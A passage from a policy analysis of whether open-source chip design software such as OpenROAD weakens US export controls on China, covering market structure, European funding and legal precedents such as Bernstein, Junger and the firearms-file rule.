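His argument depends on the two markets staying separate. He describes several obstacles for newcomers at the leading edge, and publishing a good router removes none of them. The big suppliers typically spend more than 35 percent of their revenue on research, which only a large company can sustain. Engineers dislike learning a new program from scratch. Foundries have to work closely with every toolmaker they support, so they may prefer to support only a few.

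Kleinhans compares the likely result to operating systems, where Windows is indispensable on desktops while Linux runs about 80 percent of internet servers. The comparison also supports a worry about his plan. He quotes a 2018 Cadence blog post that recalls how people once laughed at Linux and says OpenROAD could take away "a lot of revenue" even if it succeeded only with less advanced designs. Sales of design tools for ordinary chips help pay for research on the most advanced tools. If open software took enough of those sales, the companies whose lead makes the control possible would have less to spend on keeping that lead.

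There is little sign so far that open releases weaken these controls. Empyrean's half-year report still puts Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA alone in the first tier. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch and Junusova find a slow decline in the US share of chip design and EDA, but they link the risk to growing design capabilities in China and South Korea. They consider shortages of skilled workers and weak enforcement bigger threats than Chinese customers switching to other suppliers. The ESD Alliance, which represents the toolmakers, helped fund their work.

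Kleinhans made several forecasts in December 2022, some of them for the rest of the decade. With four years left, they stand as follows:

- **China's chip design industry would grow and probably compete internationally.** It has certainly grown. Li (2026), in *China's IC design boom nears CNY1 trillion*, puts it close to 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion, ahead of schedule. The article also reports that AI is exposing gaps in computing architecture and senior talent.
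- **Chinese toolmakers would gain market share in older processes and single design steps.** This looks likely but is harder to confirm. Empyrean earned about as much in the first half of 2026 as in the whole of 2021, when its revenue was $84 million. The market grew as well, however, and revenue alone does not give a company's share of it.
- **No Chinese supplier would offer a competitive full flow for the most advanced logic chips.** This appears to hold. Empyrean is still buying companies to fill gaps, and Huawei had to combine tools from several firms. But Huawei's chain makes the forecast less safe than it was in 2022.
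- **Open tools would not match commercial ones, and foundries would not release open PDKs for their most advanced processes.** Both forecasts have held.

One of his assumptions was that the October 2022 controls would keep Chinese factories above 14 nanometres, which would force Chinese toolmakers to work with TSMC or Samsung on anything smaller. That assumption failed: in 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's largest foundry. Chinese toolmakers can therefore develop software for an advanced process with a domestic foundry.

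This weakens his case for the control more than his case for open tools. Chinese companies with access to a domestic foundry are putting pressure on the American suppliers' lead, and would be doing so even if OpenROAD had never been released. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) similarly argues that chip controls in general can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and should be paired with sustained investment in US innovation.

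### Are factories the real limit?

Another view is that open design code is irrelevant to AI computing power because China's problem is making the chips. A perfect layout is no use to a company without a factory that can produce it. Scheffler and colleagues point out that only the foundries, not designers, can solve the shortage of advanced open PDKs.

Some simple arithmetic supports this view. The computing power a factory adds is roughly the number of good chips it makes multiplied by the performance of each one. Equipment largely determines the number. Design software mainly affects the performance, and also the size of the chip, which determines how many fit on a wafer. If a factory makes 100,000 AI chips a year and poor design tools make each one 10 percent slower, the country gets the computing power of 90,000 good ones. If the factory can get only half the machines it needs, it may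 make only 50,000. (These are invented numbers too.)

As long as Chinese firms have some workable design software, a better open tool can recover only part of a fairly small loss. If they had none, the loss would be much larger, because factories would have no advanced chips to make. Design tools are essential, but Chinese firms have more substitutes for them than for the best chipmaking machines.

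The equipment limit is also loosening. Wang (2026) reports in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* that Chinese-made machines were about 35 percent of the equipment installed in China's chip factories in 2025, up from about 25 percent a year earlier. That figure is an average across all kinds of machines and factories, so it doesn't show how much of the equipment for advanced AI chips China can replace. The hardest machines to replace may be in the other 65 percent. If the trend reaches those machines, design software could become a more important limit.

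Better design may also make up for older lithography machines. *Can Huawei's breakthrough help China's chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026) describes LogicFolding, Huawei's plan to stack circuits vertically. Huawei aims to shorten the time signals take to travel and reach the density of leading chips without the most advanced lithography. Its target is the equivalent of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

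Engineers would need software that can design several layers of circuits together. Researchers at Peking University have shown a prototype, and Empyrean has announced a checking program for stacked chips. The open research flow for two bonded dies also appeared in 2026. Commercial alternatives for this work are less mature than those for ordinary layout, so an open release could add more. But the analysts Cao cites still expect Chinese toolmakers to find it hard to end the American suppliers' dominance.

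### Could open tools erode the controls slowly?

The effects of open releases may add up even if no single release matters much. Students could learn chip design on free software, toolmakers could build on public code, and companies could gradually become less dependent on American suppliers. On this argument, each improvement permanently reduces what later controls can achieve, because published code stays available.

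The claim about training is plausible, but the available evidence, which is European, is against it. NLnet reports that European students mostly learn on commercial tools, because their universities get large discounts and employers ask for those skills. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) mentions a service that gives more than 600 European universities commercial tools at nominal cost. Chinese universities may differ, especially those on the Entity List, where staff could have a much stronger reason to teach with open software. There seem to be no published figures on how many of their graduates learned this way or where they went to work.

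Much of the knowledge would spread even without open code. The Free Silicon Foundation, a European group that promotes open chip design, used a language model to search an academic database for theses on chip design and EDA, and found 13,272. A Chinese engineer can read theses and journal papers that describe many of the algorithms OpenROAD's developers used. Working code saves the engineer from implementing and debugging those algorithms, which can be a lot of work.

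iEDA, the Chinese open project for physical design, is the best example of a base on which domestic toolmakers could build. It also complicates the argument. If American developers stopped publishing, iEDA would still exist, and some of the engineers who now improve OpenROAD might improve iEDA instead. No evidence has come to light that a commercial Chinese tool depends on either project.

Companies can also reduce their dependence gradually. A chip designer might first replace its simulator with Verilator, then use Yosys for early estimates, and keep buying American software for the final layout. If a new restriction then cut off its supplier, the designer would have fewer programs to replace. This probably happens already, since chip companies routinely use Verilator. But companies will likely replace their final layout and sign-off tools last, and those tools matter most to a control on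 advanced chips.

It is therefore reasonable to argue that open releases gradually weaken these controls, but there is almost no data on how quickly. Open-source components in a major Chinese design-software company's products would be better evidence.

### Were the controls on design software strong to begin with?

Richardson and Aarne doubt that the controls have achieved much, with or without open tools. They point first to Huawei's 7-nanometre chip, which they believe Huawei designed with controlled American software, although the company had been on the Entity List for four years.

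Analysts had cited ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019 as proof that cutting off design software works. Richardson and Aarne reply that both companies lost much more than software. The restrictions on Huawei also cut off American processors and TSMC's manufacturing, and the October 2022 controls also restricted chipmaking equipment and foreign fabrication. Every control on design software that they know of came with controls on hardware. They conclude that analysts probably credited the software controls with damage caused by the hardware controls.

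This is a good objection to the evidence for the controls, because when a company loses its tools and its factory together, no one can tell from its later troubles how much each loss contributed. But the same problem makes it hard to show that the software controls had no effect. Huawei might have designed its chip sooner, or made it better, if it could have bought tools and support normally.

The evidence on how Huawei got its tools is also thin. Richardson and Aarne rely partly on anonymous experts, and mention a rumour that Huawei signed a multi-year contract just before the 2022 controls. Huawei had been listed since 2019, so it is unclear how such a contract would have been lawful without a licence. They consider evasion through intermediaries the most likely explanation, but they do not trace the software used to design the 7-nanometre chip to any particular deal.

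The six-week cutoff in 2025 came closer to testing software controls on their own, because it denied design software to many customers who could still use foreign factories. It was too short to show the effect on their chips. The US government traded the end of the cutoff for faster exports of Chinese minerals, which suggests that Beijing valued access to the software. This is indirect evidence that a long cutoff would hurt, though perhaps mainly makers of ordinary chips.

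If controls on design software have little effect, open releases have little to weaken. Stronger controls would change this. Richardson and Aarne discuss selling design tools only through the cloud, with better checks on customers, so that suppliers could see suspicious use. They don't expect this to stop a determined company by itself. If it did work well enough that Huawei could no longer get any American tool, open software would compete only with Chinese commercial tools, and each improvement to OpenROAD might matter more.

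How much open releases weaken the controls depends on the quality of Chinese design tools, and accounts of that quality differ. Richardson and Aarne say Empyrean has a full design flow for 28-nanometre chips, which it offered about 13 years after Cadence did. In 2022 Kleinhans wrote that Empyrean had a complete flow only for analogue chips. The company's recent purchases suggest that any full digital flow it sells still has weak parts.

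### Do controls push users and money towards open tools?

Export controls could also strengthen open projects. A company that fears losing its supplier has a reason to try software that nobody can switch off, and a government that worries about depending on American suppliers has a reason to fund it.

Europe offers the best evidence on funding. In March 2025 the Chips JU, the EU's public-private partnership for semiconductors, opened a call for open-source design tools with an indicative EU budget of €20 million. It announced the results on 11 December 2025, according to its own notice. The partnership chose three projects, which will get a combined total of more than €37 million from the EU and member states, according to DQ India's *Chips JU advances quantum and semiconductor innovation with an investment over €659mn*.

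One of them aims to build a complete open design flow for digital chips at 65 to 28 nanometres. Its entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, says it addresses "Europe's dependency on costly, foreign EDA tools". A sister project on productivity and verification runs until May 2029, according to *ODE4EC-PIV*, a page from the Austrian research funding agency FFG.

The call opened on 4 March and first proposals were due on 29 April, before BIS sent its first letter on 23 May, so the call was not a reaction to the 2025 cutoff. Its case for open tools is based on high prices, restricted access and a shortage of engineers, not US export controls. The FOSSi Foundation's *Roadmap and Recommendations for Open Source EDA in Europe*, whose working draft dates from October 2024, had already named technological sovereignty as a benefit.

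Concern about dependence has become more explicit since then. Nebel and Weigel (2025) argued for open-source design tools in *Open-source Design Tools for Sovereign Chip Development*, a July 2025 paper for the German academy acatech, but accepted that the tools did not yet meet industry's requirements. Their *Addendum zum Impuls Quelloffene Designinstrumente für souveräne Chipentwicklung* (2026) opens with Europe's growing dependence on foreign suppliers in microelectronics. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Proposal for the Chips Act 2.0* (2026) listed chip design among the areas where the EU still depends on other countries.

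US controls on China may well have added to this concern by showing that Washington was willing to withhold design software. But Europeans had other reasons to want open tools, and the cutoff did not apply to European customers. A budget document that gave US export controls as the reason for a grant would be much stronger evidence.

Europe, too, still gives its main support to commercial tools. The document that announced the €20 million call also provisionally set aside €220 million for chip design start-ups, which could spend it on design licences, circuit blocks, cloud computing and manufacturing. In mid-2026 the EU's design platform was negotiating to bring in the major suppliers. According to NLnet, open-source developers complain that much of the money meant to reduce Europe's dependence goes back to those suppliers as licence fees.

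In the United States, the timing of DARPA's funding does not support the idea that controls attract money to open tools. Kleinhans puts DARPA's investment in open design software at hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than the new European projects will get. DARPA began investing before the main controls on China, and its funding for OpenROAD ended in late 2023, as the controls were tightening. OpenROAD continues as a non-profit project, with paid support from a company.

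Chinese investment seems to have gone mostly to commercial toolmakers. UniVista alone had raised more than $404 million by 2022, roughly ten times what the EU and its members will spend on the three open projects. Many of China's EDA start-ups were founded after 2018, when the technology dispute with the United States intensified. This fits the claim that controls encourage substitutes, although Chinese industrial policy would probably have supported some of these firms anyway.

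The evidence on users and contributors is even weaker. No known published count shows that the 2022 controls or the 2025 cutoff increased the number of Chinese users of OpenROAD or contributors to it.

European support could nevertheless help Chinese companies on the Entity List, which its funders did not intend. The Chips JU requires the selected projects to release their results under recognised open-source licences, so these companies will be able to download the 28-nanometre flow on the same terms as a European start-up. The flow will probably help a small company more than Huawei.

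## Could the US government bring published design code under control?

In principle, the US government could control published design code. The exclusion for published software is in BIS's own regulations, and BIS has already written exceptions to it without a new law from Congress. It is much less clear whether a rule covering design code would survive a free-speech challenge, or whether it would keep useful code away from a Chinese chip designer.

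### What BIS would have to change

The obvious step is to add a paragraph to section 734.7 that keeps certain chip design software subject to the EAR after publication. BIS can act quickly. The November 2026 rule took effect the day it was published, and Morrison Foerster notes that the public has until January 2027 to comment.

The new paragraph would probably put an ordinary router under 3D991, so a Shanghai television-chip company could still receive it without a licence. But Huawei and users in Iran can also download from a public website, and exports to them would need licences. The developers would therefore have to start screening downloads.

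The encryption rules of the 1990s suggest what such control would involve. Putting encryption code online counted as an export unless the person posting it took "precautions adequate to prevent unauthorized transfer" abroad, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Under a similar rule, a chip design project would have to ask all its users, including American students and hobbyists, who and where they were.

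BIS would probably also have to narrow section 734.8, the exclusion for fundamental research. Otherwise a university could argue that its next release was a research result and therefore outside the regulations.

The 2018 export control law loosely limits what the government can control. It states a policy of using controls only as far as necessary, for example against items that would make a "significant contribution" to another country's military potential, and calls for controls to focus on "core technologies". A program for laying out 130-nanometre sensor chips fits that description poorly, though a timing optimiser for nanosheet chips fits it better.

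### How gun files became an exception

The most useful precedent is section 734.7(c), which keeps export controls on some files for making firearms after someone posts them online. BIS explained the rule in *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020).

Until then the State Department controlled exports of most firearms. Its rules treated posting technical data where foreigners could read it as an export that needed approval. In May 2018 the government proposed to move many non-military firearms to the Commerce Department's list. Commerce's rules excluded published material, so gun files would have left US control as soon as anybody put them on a public website.

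BIS at first thought this acceptable. It changed its mind after receiving nearly 3,000 comments on the proposal, many from people worried about untraceable 3D-printed guns, and added paragraph (c) in the final rule of January 2020.

The paragraph covers only files for producing a complete firearm, or its frame or receiver, the main body that holds the working parts. The file must be on the internet in an electronic format and "ready for insertion" into a machine that will make the object. The standard example is G-code, a list of commands that control where a milling machine or printer moves and how fast. BIS did not restrict books, magazines or discussion of gun-making, and Americans can still hand or mail the files to one another inside the country.

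BIS conceded that the military usefulness of printed guns was "not significant". It was concerned that people abroad could easily get the files and make untraceable weapons. On free speech, BIS argued that the files were functional because they could cause a machine to turn physical material into a gun.

Washington State, 21 other states and the District of Columbia sued on the day the rule came out, according to Arms Control Today's *Controversial Firearms Rules Published* (2020). They saw loopholes in the limits on posting. *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key*, by the American gun-control group Everytown, describes one of these loopholes. Section 734.7(c) doesn't cover files in ordinary design formats, although common software can convert them to G-code. A court injunction kept the files under the State Department's rules for more than a year, until 26 May 2021, according to the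 Federal Register (2021). Section 734.7(c) has applied since then.

### Is a layout tool like a gun file?

OpenROAD is not very similar to a G-code file, which describes one object and goes straight into a machine. OpenROAD doesn't describe an object. Its user has to supply a circuit and a process design kit, and it produces a layout that a factory still has to manufacture.

OpenROAD is more like the program that converts a 3D model into G-code than like the gun file itself. Paragraph (c) does not appear to cover such programs, since they are not specific to guns. A finished GDSII layout of an AI chip is closer to the gun file, but it is still not "ready for insertion", because the factory must make masks from it and take each wafer through hundreds of steps.

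BIS's reason for the gun exception also doesn't apply to chip design code. Anyone with a cheap 3D printer can make a gun at home, but only a few factories can make a leading AI chip. The United States already tries to control those factories through restrictions on their equipment and the foreign direct product rule.

BIS could still argue that a router is functional software in the same sense as a gun file, because it runs automatically and a user can get a layout from it without reading its code. This argument is fair for the compiled program, but controlling only the compiled program would achieve nothing, since anyone with the public source can compile it again.

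A rule modeled closely on paragraph (c) would therefore cover published layouts of powerful chips but not the tools. It would also have the loophole the states complained about. A developer could publish the Verilog and scripts without the layout, and a user with the right process kit could regenerate the layout.

### Bernstein and Junger

Any broader rule would raise the question of whether source code is speech. Two cases about encryption come closest to answering it.

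Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He wanted to publish the source code, a paper about the program, and instructions in English. The State Department told him the program was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three. It dropped the claim about the paper after he sued. In 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department, and the case became a challenge to the EAR.

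In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that programmers write source code for other people to read, and that it can express an idea or a method. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint, which American courts treat with great suspicion. The court also objected that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests, which it considered almost no limit. An application that went to the President had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision.

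The majority also rejected the idea that an export rule does not affect free speech within the United States. It reasoned that Bernstein's own right to speak was at stake, and that this right included speaking to foreigners.

Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) notes that the court did not treat all software as expression. The judge who cast the second vote for the ruling saw merit in the dissent, according to the Internet Library.

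In September 1999 the full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). Before the rehearing could take place, the government changed the rules so that publicly available encryption source code no longer needed a license. IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* reports that Bernstein amended his complaint in 2002 to challenge the new rules too. The district court dismissed the case in 2003 because he no longer faced a concrete threat.

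Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University, and wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department decided that four of his five programs were controlled. It allowed him to export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained such code, but said he would need a licence to export the chapter electronically if it contained controlled software.

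The district court ruled against Junger because it thought what the code did outweighed what it expressed. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

The court left room for the government to restrict code. It wrote that a program's function matters when judges decide whether a restriction is justified, and that national security can outweigh free speech. It sent the case back to the lower court to consider the amended rules, and no later decision on them is known.

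### Would these rulings protect a router?

*Bernstein* and *Junger* would help developers of published design code, but less than programmers often assume. The *Bernstein* opinion has no binding force, even in California, where the OpenROAD team works. *Junger* still stands, but it binds federal courts only in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Judges elsewhere can choose whether to follow the reasoning of either case.

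Chip design code looks much like encryption code on the basic question of whether it is speech. Researchers read OpenROAD's source to learn how its algorithms work, and they publish changes to it to contribute to the debate about methods. It would be hard to justify treating Snuffle as speech but not the code for a placement algorithm.

The government would then have a harder time meeting the standard described in *Junger*, which requires it to show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way". With encryption, the government could at least argue that once a foreign army uses the program, American intelligence can no longer read its messages. With a router, someone would still have to design a competitive chip, get a foundry's data, find a factory and buy memory before it could cause that kind of harm. The government would also have to explain what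 the rule achieves when Chinese companies have commercial tools and old copies of the open ones.

Judges often defer to the government on national security. In 2001 another appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. BIS would rely on similar reasoning. It could also avoid some of the faults in the old encryption rules by naming the controlled functions precisely and setting firm deadlines. A blanket licence requirement for posting design source code would be hard to defend in court, but a narrow one backed by evidence about a particular kind of program might survive.

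### RISC-V and AI model weights

Washington has twice come close to this question in recent years, and both times published material stayed free.

The first case concerned RISC-V, an open standard that defines the instructions a processor must understand. The standard began at Berkeley in 2010, and anyone can design a RISC-V chip without paying for permission. Basilisk, the largest chip from an open design flow, is a RISC-V chip. The association that maintains the standard moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, after some members worried about trade restrictions.

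In October 2023 Reuters reported that members of Congress from both parties wanted to limit American work with China on RISC-V. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, proposed requiring any American person or company to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. Eighteen lawmakers then wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask what the administration planned to do.

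In a reply that Reuters reported in April 2024, Commerce said it was reviewing the risks and whether any of its powers would address them. It added that it had to avoid harming American companies in the international groups that develop RISC-V. The department had seen this problem after Huawei's listing in 2019, when American firms held back from technical standards meetings that Huawei attended and BIS had to write an exception to bring them back. No restriction on RISC-V is known to have followed the reply.

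Gallagher's proposal concerned joint work. That was sensible if he wanted it to have any effect, because the standard is a public document that Chinese engineers can read regardless of what Americans are allowed to do.

The other case is the *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025. It created control-list entry 4E091 for model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training and needs in order to run. The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, and exporting their weights to any country required a licence or an exception.

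BIS excluded all published weights from the control, using the definition in section 734.7(a). According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), it also excluded closed models that were less powerful than the best open one. Each stronger open release could therefore have freed some closed models from the control. The rule's security guidelines for data centres did not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

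BIS never enforced the entry, and removed it along with most of the rule in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster reports.

This is fairly strong evidence of how BIS has thought about publication. Anyone with enough computers can run a published model immediately, whereas a router is several steps away from an AI chip. BIS left published models alone even while it was trying to license AI chips worldwide, so it would need a new reason to control published routers. It did not say that it lacked the power, though, and a later administration could weigh the risks differently.

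If weaker closed models are exempt because a control is pointless once the public has something as good, the same reasoning would apply to design software. The government would respond to a strong open tool by relaxing the rules on commercial tools that are no better.

### Would a control work in practice?

If BIS controlled OpenROAD, the controls would legally cover copies already in China, so one Shenzhen company might need a US licence to pass its copy to another. BIS would have no practical way of detecting the transfer. It could exempt everything published before a certain date, which would be easier to defend, but Chinese engineers would then have a lawful starting point for their own version.

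Many maintainers of open tools, including Yosys and KLayout, are outside the United States. If their code became controlled because a copy was on an American server, they could move the repository to a European server, much as the RISC-V association moved to Switzerland.

Code with authors in several countries would be more complicated to control. The 25 percent test for American content in foreign-made software measures that content by value. Free software has no price, so BIS would have to specify how to calculate the American share.

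Allied law would not help, because the EU's own exemption for public-domain software would let a German university host code that an American one had taken down. Changing that exemption through the Wassenaar Arrangement would require consensus among its members, including Russia. The United States could try to persuade a smaller group of allies to act outside Wassenaar, as it did with some newer chip controls, but the EU is funding open design tools itself and would be hard to convince.

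The burden within the United States would depend on the code's classification. If the code stayed in 3D991, a Chinese graduate student in California could still read it without a licence, but an Iranian student could not. If BIS put it in a stricter entry such as 3D006, the Chinese student would need a licence too. Either way, a laboratory would have to check who could see code that is now on a public website.

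Researchers could not simply switch to commercial tools, because they are not allowed to benchmark them and cannot edit them. Results such as the AI agents' improvements to OpenROAD would also be harder to check, because other groups need the changed code to test them.

The Pentagon would be restricting software it paid for, and small American firms and defence researchers would lose some of the benefit. There is no known dollar estimate of these losses, but Americans would bear them immediately, while the harm to Huawei would be small as long as it has other tools.

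### Narrower options

The government could attach conditions to its grants. A Defense Department contract might let a university publish a general-purpose router but require the agency's consent to release a module that works only on gate-all-around chips. BIS would not have to change section 734.7, and the restriction would apply before the code was public, when it could still have some effect. The free-speech problem would also be smaller, because the researchers would have agreed to the terms in return for money.

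However, the condition would bind only those who accept the funding. OpenROAD no longer receives DARPA funding, and Europe's open-tool projects have to publish. If the agency could block publication, the results would fall outside the fundamental research exclusion until the agency cleared them, so the university would have to monitor which foreign students saw the work. Since 1985, a presidential directive, NSDD-189, has directed agencies to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. Such conditions make sense for an occasional project close to advanced manufacturing, but would do more harm than good as a standard clause.

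The US government could restrict the help Americans give Chinese companies, since expertise is scarcer than code. A foundry that wants to use OpenROAD has to adapt it to a confidential process, and an experienced maintainer could save the foundry a lot of time. Section 744.6 already restricts some help for advanced Chinese factories but exempts work with published software. BIS could narrow that exemption so that a maintainer would need a licence to help such a factory privately, even with the unmodified public version.

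This would leave the code online, and it is probably the best targeted of the three options. The gain would be modest, because private help that involves a foundry's confidential rules can already require a licence. Non-American maintainers in Vienna or Munich could still take the job. AI coding agents can also do more and more of the work of adapting the software, so an American expert is less necessary than in 2023, when Gallagher made his proposal.

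The rule's effects would depend heavily on how it was drafted. Volunteers who answer questions in public forums often don't know who is asking. If the rule covered public answers, cautious developers would stop replying to anyone who seemed to be Chinese, and American projects would lose bug reports and patches. A rule limited to private work for a known advanced-node factory would avoid most of this.

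The remaining option is for developers to send certain kinds of code to BIS, which could object before release. In principle this is the most precise approach, because officials could stop one unusually sensitive module and let everything else through. They might also catch foundry data that a developer had included by mistake.

It is also the closest to what the Bernstein panel condemned. A short deadline, a precise list of functions and a right to go to court would improve its chances, but developers would still need an official's permission to publish. It would also suit open-source work badly, because projects like OpenROAD publish small changes all the time, and a reviewer who took even two weeks over each would halt development. If BIS reviewed only major releases, the sensitive code might already be public in the daily changes.

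The reviewers would also need to know which code was dangerous. When BIS wrote entry 3D006, it was not even sure which tools the entry would cover. A voluntary service would be easier to justify. A team unsure about a module could ask for advice, get a reply within a fixed time, and remain free to publish. The service would not stop a developer determined to release the code, but it could help one who had not realised that a file contained a foundry's secrets.
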